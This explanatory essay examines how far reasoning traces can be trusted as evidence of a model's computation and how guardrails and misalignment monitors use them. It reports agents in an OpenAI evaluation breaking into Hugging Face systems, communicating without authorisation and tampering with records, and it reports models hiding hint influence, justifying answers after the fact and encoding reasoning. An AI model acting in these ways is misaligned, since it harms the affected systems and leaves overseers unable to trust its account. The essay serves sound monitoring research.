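# Reasoning traces as interpretability signals and the false confidence they can create in guarded LLM systems

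## What is a reasoning trace, and where does it sit in a guarded system?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before its final answer. That intermediate text is the reasoning trace, which much of the research literature calls the chain of thought. On a hard math problem, the trace may run to pages of attempts and abandoned ideas before a one-line answer.

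People first obtained reasoning traces by asking ordinary chat models to "think step by step". Reasoning models are instead trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, as OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains. This training favours traces that lead to well-rewarded answers, but in its plain form nobody grades the trace itself. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see this as an opportunity, because a trace that no one has trained to look good may contain things that training has pushed out of the answer, such as an intent to misbehave.

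Because of that hope, people came to treat the trace as an interpretability signal, or observable evidence of how a model reached its output. Whether they should depends on how the model produces the trace and how much of it reaches the person or program reading it.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, put the whole process into one line. Let $S_0$ be the user's prompt, $S_k$ the text after $k$ steps, and $M$ the model. Then

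$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means "append". The model takes in all the text so far, produces one token, adds it to the end, and starts again on the slightly longer text. Trace tokens and answer tokens come out of the same loop.

Earlier trace tokens influence later ones because they are part of the input. If a model has written "the order arrived 12 days ago", changing 12 to 40 may change everything after it. But each pass through the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, and outputs only one token, so the phrase is not a record of what happened inside the network.

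Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. The person would write down what they need after the next reset, possibly in private shorthand, and leave most of their thinking off the board.

Their arithmetic example uses the Catalan numbers, which turn up in counting problems and begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each one from those before it, as in 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. If the program writes every result to a list and reads the list back in, it needs all the earlier numbers to reach 42. But the list doesn't show the multiplications or which method the program used. Another program could produce the same list by multiplying 14 by 3, since each Catalan number is a known multiple of the one before. A third could add 10 to everything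 it writes and subtract 10 from everything it reads. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program would still compute the right results, but the list would mislead anyone who assumed it showed them directly.

So a trace can be useful to the model while being incomplete or meaning something other than what it appears to mean. The Catalan programs show only that this is possible. Levy and colleagues also hold that real traces are not faithful explanations, and they base that claim on experiments with real models.

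Korbak and colleagues start from the same mechanism but are more hopeful. Nearly all leading models use an architecture called the Transformer, a stack of layers through which information travels upward. Later positions in the text can draw on internal results from earlier positions, so a partial result can influence later tokens without appearing as a word. But information can travel from a high layer back to a lower one only through a written token, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the trace. Korbak and colleagues add that models learn from human text to use words much as people do, so by default people can understand what passes through. They also acknowledge that some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the trace, and that a short chain of steps need not appear there at all. The argument also depends on the architecture. Researchers have built models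 that carry reasoning forward as numerical vectors instead of words, and Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* proposes that companies have outsiders verify how much serial computation their models can do without writing it out.

### One request through a guarded system

A guardrail is a component around a model that checks prompts, traces, answers or actions and can block them. Some guardrails apply fixed rules. Others hand the safe-or-unsafe judgment to a guard model, which is itself a language model or a classifier. Among the examples in *guardscope* (2026), a paper on what such controls actually check, are Llama Guard, a classifier that screens text, and ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents and tests an agent's sequence of actions against them. (An agent is a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending an email or running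 code.)

For example, an online shop might use a reasoning model with a refund tool as its support assistant. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund to a new card. The shop allows refunds only within 30 days and only to the original card.

The customer's message first goes through a prompt check. NVIDIA's *How Guardrails Work* lists the common jobs at this stage: content safety, keeping to the topic, masking personal data, and detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. The prompt check has no trace to examine because the model has not run yet.

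Next, the model writes its trace using the message, the shop's instructions and the order record. It might note there that the order is 12 days old and that a refund is due. The model then makes a tool call, a structured instruction with an order number, an amount and a card number.

Before the shop's software carries out the call, an action check examines it. In the design that *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tests, this check receives the agent's current plan, the proposed call and its arguments. It passes the call, blocks it, or returns feedback so that the agent can revise and retry. If the retries run out, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) suggests checking whether the agent is allowed to use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, and whether sensitive fields come from trusted sources.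 The shop could catch the wrong card this way by using the call and the order record, without the reasoning trace.

After the tool runs or the check blocks it, the model writes its answer to the customer, and an output check examines that answer. The developer decides whether the output check also receives the trace. NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content* explains that its NeMo Guardrails toolkit separates the trace from the answer and stores it in its own variable. A developer can then search the trace for forbidden phrases, or include it with the answer in a prompt to a moderation model, which outputs yes or no on whether to block the answer.

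Some models return no trace. The moderation prompt then contains only the answer, but the yes-or-no verdict looks the same as when a trace is included. One sample check in the guide approves the reasoning whenever the trace is missing. NVIDIA offers these samples for teaching and warns against copying them into production. If a team copied this check anyway and later switched to a model without visible traces, the check would approve every response.

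The last part of the system is the log. In the example in NVIDIA's *Observability for NeMo Guardrails*, the log records each check's type and name, whether it stopped the request, and how many calls it made to a language model. These fields document the guardrail's decisions, but an auditor who wants to know what the assistant wrote on its way to the refund also needs the reasoning trace, which someone must have saved. Engineers also use "trace" for the record of a whole run, including its tool calls, results and errors, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* uses the word in that sense. A run record documents events, whereas a reasoning trace is text that the model generated.

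The shop may also run a monitor, which is a person or model that reads traces, answers or actions to detect a specified behaviour, such as refunds outside policy. Some monitors only raise an alarm and leave the blocking to something else. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes it as now common practice to use a language model as the monitor and to show it the agent's actions, its trace, or both.

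An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, rather than its text, to detect a property, such as whether a conversation concerns weapons. Attaching one requires access to the model's internals, which the company running the model has but a shop renting it over the internet normally does not. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal monitoring system with probes at the lowest layer and a model-based reviewer, investigating agents and human responders above them.

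### Four tiers of access

These observers might all say they have looked at "the model's reasoning", but they would mean different things by it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the material into four tiers by how close it is to the computation.

| Tier | What it contains | Who might have it in the shop example |
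|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations, attention patterns, causal pathways | The company that runs the model, through probes and similar tools |
| II. Raw trace | The reasoning tokens exactly as the model generated them | The output check, if the provider returns them |
| III. Processed trace | A summary, or a filtered or compressed version | The output check and the shop's staff, if the provider returns only this |
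| IV. User-facing explanation | The account in an interface or report | The customer |

Each step down the table can lose something a monitor needs or add something false. The step from the computation to the raw trace loses whatever the network worked out but did not write down, and the words it did write may not have the role in the computation that they seem to have.

Li and colleagues expect trace summaries to drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction in the raw trace, and to introduce false coherence or unsupported claims. Suppose the raw trace contains "policy is original card only, maybe the old one expired, not sure, go with the new card". A summary might read "Checked the refund policy and issued the refund." This omits both the doubt and the breach of policy, and gives the reader the impression that the model completed the check. The customer's version, "We have refunded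 your order in line with our policy", is even further from the raw trace. Whoever designs that message wants it to be clear, compliant and perhaps persuasive, and it can be all of these without matching how the model reached its decision.

Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the first two tiers. Their warning about summaries and user-facing explanations rests on reasoning, and they leave the size of the distortion to future work. Material closer to the computation is also not necessarily easier to use, since activations are the closest and nobody can read them directly.

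### Visible, faithful, monitorable

Li and colleagues also separate the properties that people claim for a trace. (They define a fourth, whether researchers can pin a behaviour to a compact mechanism inside the model, which matters less for guardrails.)

Reasoning is visible when an observer can access some version of it. If the shop's staff can open the trace behind the lamp refund, the reasoning is visible to them, even if the trace is wrong or useless.

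Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. For a single step to be faithful, Li and colleagues require that the activations encode its content and that this encoding helps cause the output. Suppose the trace gives the order's age, 12 days, as the reason for the refund. The step is faithful if the order's age drove the decision, but not if the model would have granted the refund at any age because the customer mentioned being a lawyer. In that case, the step is unfaithful even though the age is correct and the policy makes it relevant.

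Monitorability is the degree to which a given monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the evidence it receives. OpenAI calls it two-sided because it depends on the monitor as well as the agent. Li and colleagues add that the monitor has to beat a baseline on new cases. If 95 refunds in 100 are proper, a monitor that always answers "proper" is right 95 per cent of the time but detects no improper refunds. If another monitor reads the traces and catches most of the improper ones with few false alarms, improper refunds are monitorable, at least by that monitor in similar cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By that definition, a system could be monitorable without a reasoning trace.

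One of these claims can be true of the shop when another is false. The provider may withhold a faithful trace. A visible trace may give a false reason for the refund, while the monitor still catches the wrong card from the tool call. Or the trace may faithfully set out a tax calculation that the monitor lacks the knowledge to check. Faithfulness and monitorability also diverge in experiments.

Product documentation tends to conflate the visibility of a trace with its faithfulness. NVIDIA's guide to reasoning content says that traces ["reveal how the model arrives at its conclusions"](S11), which is a claim about faithfulness, but the feature it describes only makes traces visible.

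*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern models in use, states that providers expose a reasoning trace, but that current evidence does not establish that the trace matches the computation that produced the model's answer.

Li and colleagues therefore ask anyone who makes a claim about oversight to say which links in the chain from model to trace to output to monitor the claim depends on. In their example, a university audits an AI tutor that may give in to false appeals to authority. The university needs a monitor that works on the tutor's traces and answers to flag the cases where this happens. If it wants to show students the trace as an account of how the tutor reached its answer, it needs evidence that the trace reflects the tutor's computation, which even a perfect monitor would not provide.

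## Who relies on reasoning traces in deployed systems, and what do they see?

Developers can read the raw text of every trace their models produce, and they already use it to make decisions at a scale no human staff could match. Their customers usually get a summary or an empty field.

### The argument for reading traces

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, argued for monitoring traces. If a harmful plan takes too many dependent steps for a model to work out without writing, some of the plan should appear in the trace. They think many of the most serious harms require such plans, because sabotaging a project or copying a model out of a company unnoticed takes planning.

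On easier tasks, models don't need the trace but often write out their intentions anyway. As long as this habit lasts, monitoring can catch misbehaviour there too. Models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, manipulate data or obey instructions planted on a website often write this in their traces, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack". Traces can also help researchers spot a faulty test, such as one that the model has recognised as a test. Korbak and colleagues don't know how much of this success depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on habit. This matters because they expect that future models may have incentives to drop the habit.

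They also call this opportunity fragile. More reinforcement learning could make traces less like readable English, since nothing in that training rewards legibility. Grading the trace itself during training, even just for length or style, may make it reflect the model's decisions less well. So they ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions, for example by going back to an earlier version of a model if later training has made its traces harder to monitor.

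They warn most bluntly about tasks that need no written reasoning. A model can misbehave on those without leaving any sign in its trace, so a clean trace is weak evidence of safety, and they caution against a "false sense of safety". The fragility has since shown up in a leading model. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

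### Developers monitoring agents

OpenAI, for example, already acts on this argument by monitoring its internal coding agents. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, relays figures OpenAI gave in March 2026. By then, a reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert, which calls for human review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. No session raised the highest alert.

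That works out at roughly seven alerts a day, which a small team can handle. The trace is also used only to decide whether a person should take a look, so if the monitor wrongly flags a harmless session, a reviewer loses some time. The zero at the top level is harder to interpret. It may mean that no agent did anything severe or that the monitor missed a severe case, and it's impossible to tell which from the count alone.

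OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, it lists "universal monitoring of full trajectories" among the protections for its internal use of the model. A trajectory is the whole sequence of an agent's steps, and OpenAI includes reasoning traces in it.

The company also monitors agents that its customers build. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes this monitoring as part of the strengthened safeguards for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reads an agent's reasoning and actions when the stakes are high, such as when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes, and it can stop the conversation. If the online shop's support assistant began deleting order records, OpenAI might halt it based on reasoning that the shop never sees.

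OpenAI tells customers that a flag calls for a review and doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions. It adds that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and that customers should keep requiring human approval for consequential actions. That approval is especially important because the system checks the agent's work asynchronously, without holding actions back, so a bad action can go through before the system stops the conversation.

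How far OpenAI's monitoring covers a customer depends on how the customer uses the API, which they may have chosen for other reasons. According to the coverage table in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the system can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer uses the newer Responses API with one of three features that let OpenAI recognise the next request as part of the same conversation. Without those features, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can send alerts, but it doesn't stop the conversation. It doesn't monitor requests through the older Chat Completions interface in this way. This last gap is smaller for agents on GPT-6 Astra, because Astra can call tools only through the Responses API.

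### The Hugging Face incident

Gaps in coverage were also the problem in the best-known failure of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that its trace monitoring had until then concentrated on internal coding agents rather than research workloads like this one. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

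OpenAI now says that its current trace monitor "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the evidence was in the traces before anyone looked for it. When OpenAI later reviewed the traces from one of the training runs behind the main model involved, it could measure how often agents had communicated without authorisation, and found that serious cases had risen sharply during training.

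But OpenAI revised and expanded its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what it had missed. A monitor that succeeds on a case its developers have already studied may do worse on new ones. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that constantly raised alarms would have caught the agents too. No outsider has confirmed the claim either. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation that took part in an independent investigation, lists the effectiveness of safeguards as outside that investigation's scope.

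Paging someone earlier might not have been enough, because people misjudged the warnings they did get. On 27 June, during an earlier run of the same evaluation, a conventional security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised service offline, made repairs, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations two days later.

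OpenAI's new rules address this by changing what happens when responders are unsure. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If those people can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The trace matters much more here than in the review of coding agents, because an alert that nobody can explain is now enough to stop an experiment.

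In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Anselm Küsters argues that trace monitoring offers little practical protection, because spotting a problem in one trajectory is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of them. The distinction is right, and the response to the June alert supports it, but the conclusion seems too strong. Seven alerts a day from tens of millions of sessions suggest that a developer can keep the volume manageable, although they don't show how many real problems such a monitor misses.

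### Traces as evidence after the fact

After the incident, METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, also used the traces. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, each covering one agent's run, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over about three weeks.

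A monitor has to notice that something is wrong, and the agents' actions alone may show that. An investigator also wants to know why the agents acted. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they recognised the break-in as outside their assigned tasks and joined in regardless. A log of commands could hardly support that finding. The finding also depends on the traces being at least roughly faithful, because METR took what the agents wrote as the reason for what they did.

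The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They couldn't always work out what a passage of reasoning meant. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated were also wrong in places because agents had tampered with the record, though only on a small scale. Readers of the published report see less than the investigators did. The private version for OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

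Even so, METR had raw traces, access to OpenAI's staff and about $400,000 in computing credits. Few organisations investigating an incident with a commercial model will have comparable access or resources.

### What the three largest providers return

A paying customer of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gets at best a processed trace, the third of the four tiers of access. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw trace. On Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers get an empty field by default and have to request the summary. According to *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI also provides summaries on request and withholds the raw tokens. Google's documentation for the Gemini API describes the same approach.

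| Provider | Raw trace | Summary | What else the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Never | On request for newer models; by default for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | An encrypted copy of the full reasoning |
| OpenAI | Never | On request, sometimes after the customer's organisation has verified its identity | Encrypted reasoning on request, and a count of reasoning tokens |
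| Google | Never | On request | Encrypted "thought signatures", and a count of reasoning tokens |

The encrypted copies let a model continue its earlier reasoning in a later request. The customer's software stores the encrypted text and sends it back unchanged. The shop could therefore have the complete reasoning behind every refund in its own database, but in a form it can't read.

Token counts show customers how much of the output is hidden from them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a response uses 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning. The customer pays for all of them but sees only the other 162, plus a summary if requested. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer isn't a workaround on Anthropic's recent models, because the request may lead to a refusal.

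Anthropic says that showing summaries instead of raw traces prevents misuse. Korbak and colleagues note that users who could see traces might report problems, but that making traces public also puts pressure on developers to train them to look harmless, which could make them useless as evidence. They don't recommend for or against showing traces.

Anthropic uses a separate model to summarise reasoning traces, and the model that did the reasoning never sees the summary. If a summary gives a plausible reason for a refund, the shop can't tell whether that reason was in the original trace or was introduced by the summariser. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but neither it, OpenAI nor Google gives figures on how often their summaries omit something important. Customers can't measure this because they don't have the raw traces. Researchers who run an open model themselves can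 see its raw traces, but summarising them would test the researchers' own summariser, not a provider's.

How much the limits of a reasoning summary matter depends on the decision. Google suggests that developers read the summaries when a model gives an unexpected response, to see how it "arrived at its conclusion", and then use what they learn to steer the model towards the right result. This overstates what a summary can show, but the practice is fairly safe because a developer who changes a prompt can run it again and see whether the result improves. A shop that uses a summary to decide whether last month's refund was proper can't test its conclusion that way, so it would do better to start from the order record and the tool call.

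Commercial agent platforms also keep logs. *Beyond Training* notes that Amazon's Bedrock, a service for running models from several companies, provides audit logging but doesn't sign individual tool calls. Anthropic and Google attach signatures to reasoning. A signature lets the provider confirm that its own model wrote the text and that nobody has altered it since. Outside auditors can't check this independently, and a valid signature isn't evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

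### What record-keeping law asks for

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit, to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, support the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different rule. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

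The 2024 text set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. A deployer therefore has to check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to it.

A refund assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, so suppose a bank uses a reasoning model to decide on loans. A reasoning trace alone would not meet the bank's logging duty, because it may not record when the decision was made, which version of the system made it, what the credit database returned or whether an employee overrode it. An ordinary event log can record all of these. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) similarly directs regulators to a schema for logging an agent's actions.

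The trace could still help with the Act's purposes. If the reasoning behind several refusals repeatedly mentions the applicants' neighbourhoods, the bank has found a risk that it might have missed in the event log. It should then check its decisions for a pattern, since the reason in a trace may be wrong, and the problem may exist even if the trace never mentions neighbourhoods. If the bank used one of the three large providers, it would have to do this from summaries, because encrypted reasoning in its archive would be no use to anyone who needed to read it.

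Developers' internal testing largely escapes these rules. Küsters argues that the Hugging Face incident probably fell outside the Act's reporting requirements, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The year's most informative traces therefore came from a setting where the Act may not have required any reporting. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) discuss the same summer's incidents and argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

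### Deployable, but weak as a defence

Governance researchers have also rated trace monitoring as a policy tool. *Beyond Training*, by Samar Ansari, sorts twenty ways of governing models in use and scores each for readiness from 1, "currently deployable", to 4, "speculative". To test the scores, a second rater independently scored seven of the twenty and agreed with Ansari on five. Chain-of-thought monitoring was one of the two they disagreed on. Ansari gave it a 1, and the second rater gave it a 2, "near-term".

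Ansari argued that three large vendors already expose reasoning in some form, and thought that whether this reasoning is faithful affects how well the mechanism works, not whether anyone can deploy it. The second rater, an engineer from outside the field, found it hard to separate exposing a trace from trusting it, and wasn't sure that such different vendor approaches amounted to one mechanism. Ansari had predicted both objections in a sealed note, and let the 1 stand because the study's procedure called for revision only when scores differed by more than a point.

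The second rater seems to be right. The study's definition requires that a verifier can detect deception in the reasoning and follow the causal path from prompt to output, which takes more than receiving some text. Under its rules, raters should also choose the more cautious score when they are unsure. And vendors expose less than the study records. Ansari, using documentation captured in May 2026, lists Anthropic as returning raw traces to callers who request them, but Anthropic's current documentation rules this out.

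The two positions are close in practice. Ansari also assesses which adversaries each mechanism could withstand, and finds trace monitoring adequate only against users of low or medium capability. Ansari advises against relying on it to control more capable users until researchers have settled whether traces are faithful.

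## Does the trace report what produced the answer?

No single test can settle whether traces are faithful, because a trace can differ from the computation behind an answer in several ways, and a test that catches one may miss the others.

### Three faults and their tests

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, describe three such faults.

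In post-hoc justification, the model settles on its answer before the trace begins or early in it, and the rest of the trace justifies that answer. For example, a model might grant a refund because the customer mentioned a lawyer, but give the order's age as the reason.

In internalized reasoning, writing a longer text helps the model by giving it extra passes through the network, but the words don't describe what those passes compute. In an extreme case, researchers trained models to write meaningless dots in place of reasoning without losing performance.

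In encoded reasoning, the trace carries information through a private convention instead of its ordinary meaning, like the Catalan program that added 10 to every number on its list.

Each fault calls for different tests. To test for post-hoc justification, researchers can plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions it. They can also remove the trace, cut it short or insert mistakes. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on what they removed or changed. To test for internalized reasoning, they replace the trace with unrelated text of the same length. If removing the trace changes the answer but replacing it doesn't, the model needed the extra text but not its content. To test for encoded reasoning, they paraphrase the trace. A model that relied only on the trace's meaning should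 still reach the same answer.

Liu and colleagues score edits by how much they change the probability of the model's original answer. If $p$ is that probability with the trace and $q$ the probability without it, then

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p - \log q}{-(\log p + \log q)}$$

A trace that makes no difference scores 0. If removing the trace cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.84. The formula exaggerates small differences when the model is almost certain either way, since a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 still scores 0.50. Anyone using the score should also look at the probabilities.

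To check their scores, Liu and colleagues deliberately trained copies of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to have each fault. One copy saw the right answer in every prompt and learned to write out the usual working anyway. Another learned to write reasoning from an unrelated puzzle before giving the correct answer, and a third learned to reason in a private code. The scores distinguished these copies. This is a reasonable first check, but the researchers made the faults as pronounced as they could, and milder ones in ordinary models may be harder to detect.

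Removing a trace also shows only whether the model could have reached the answer without it. A model that could have done so may still have used the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that such tests generally assess a whole model or a whole response, so they don't identify which steps of a trace mattered.

### How the hint test works

Suppose a researcher puts 200 multiple-choice questions to a model twice, first plainly and then with a hint that points to a wrong option. In the second round, 60 answers switch to the hinted option. Only those 60 count, because the hint made no visible difference to the other 140. If 15 of the 60 traces mention the hint, the score is

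$$\frac{\text{switched answers whose trace mentions the hint}}{\text{switched answers}} = \frac{15}{60} = 25\%$$

The 25% score means that 45 of the 200 answers changed when the researcher added a hint of their choosing, and the traces for those answers didn't mention it. It doesn't mean that three quarters of the model's traces are unfaithful. The calculation also assumes that the hint caused all 60 switches. If 12 of the 45 answers would have changed anyway, because the model's answers vary between runs, their traces correctly omit the hint and the score should be 15 out of 48, or 31%.

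In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach of adding a cue to the prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They found that models followed cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, from the same year, Lanham and colleagues truncated, paraphrased or added mistakes to the traces of Claude models. They found that how much the answers depended on the traces varied widely between tasks. Both studies predate today's reasoning models.

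Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They planted six types of hint in questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their main results, which were that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

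### Twelve open-weight models

Chen and colleagues tested two models. Young repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight models from nine developers, with their raw traces visible. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a hint changed the model's answer to the wrong option the hint pointed to.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged that 69.7% of the traces acknowledged the hint as a reason for the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but their rates were 56.3% and 81.0%.

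| Hint | What the prompt claims | Switched answers | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor favours this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
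| Unethical | Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. It switched only 186 answers and added no words that could be mentioned in a trace, so Young left it out of these rates.

Traces left out social pressure more often than rule-breaking. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations, and that deferring to an authority conflicts with how developers train them to reason, but the study doesn't test either idea. The pattern is a problem for the online shop because its customers are more likely to claim authority than to offer a stolen answer key. Cornish and Rogers found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

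DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's hint study, almost double its 39% in the earlier one. The increase can't be credited to the model, because Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge may have accepted looser acknowledgements.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a second paper on the same runs, compares what the traces and the answers mentioned. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where the model's answer followed a hint, words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, neither did in 11.8%, and only the answer did in 0.5%. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the traces contained such words, but none of the 819 answers did.

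So someone who reads only the answers will miss most of the influences that the raw traces mention. Customers of the three largest providers are close to that position, since they get the answer and at most a summary. The omission isn't necessarily concealment, because the prompts asked the models to select one option, and a short answer has little room to mention what influenced it. The counts are also rough, because Young searched for keywords that include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a trace could easily contain without referring to the hint.

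### When the answer comes first

A planted hint is an artificial cause. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for post-hoc justification on ordinary questions by estimating when a model had settled on its answer. At successive points in each trace, they made three readings:

- An activation probe, trained to predict the final answer, read the model's internal state.
- The researchers cut off the trace and made the model answer immediately.
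- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it had reached, if any.

If the probe and the forced answer are right long before the monitor is, the model's internal state already contains a conclusion that the text doesn't yet show. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step onward. R1's trace still included text about needing to recall the term, followed by three passes through all four options.

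To measure this over many questions, they compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose as the trace went on. A score of 0 means that the two rose together. R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU questions, many of which mainly require recall, and 0.012 on the much harder GPQA questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227. The lower GPQA scores fit the argument by Korbak and colleagues that difficult problems force reasoning into the text. The fit is much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, whose GPQA score stayed well above 0, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee an informative trace.

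Hesitation in a trace is fairly good evidence that the model was uncertain. In Boppana and colleagues' study of R1 on MMLU, the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 traces. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. But the researchers found no consistent relationship in timing between a written change of mind and a shift in the probe's reading, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the model changed course at the point where it wrote that it did.

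An answer that a probe detects early may be a first guess that the rest of the trace checks. On a question about Python 3, R1's probe reached 90% confidence in an option that was correct only for Python 2. The trace then covered the difference between the versions, and both the trace and the probe moved to another option. Such corrections seem to be uncommon on easier questions. When the researchers stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they kept 97% of its performance and saved 68% of the tokens.

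### Right answers with invalid working

An auditor who can't see inside a model might take a correct answer as a sign that the trace is sound. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested that inference in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used artificial arithmetic word problems because a program can check every step of the working against the problem. They trained small models from scratch, using only valid traces, on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on 4,096 problems of each length, including lengths above 15.

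| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 (7.5%) |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 (31.6%) |

About half of the 750 invalid traces at the greatest length would pass a check of only grammar and arithmetic. They are invalid because a step uses the wrong quantity. In one sample problem, each manatee has 21 salivary glands and each salt marsh has 21 manatees. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands still gets the right total, because both numbers are 21.

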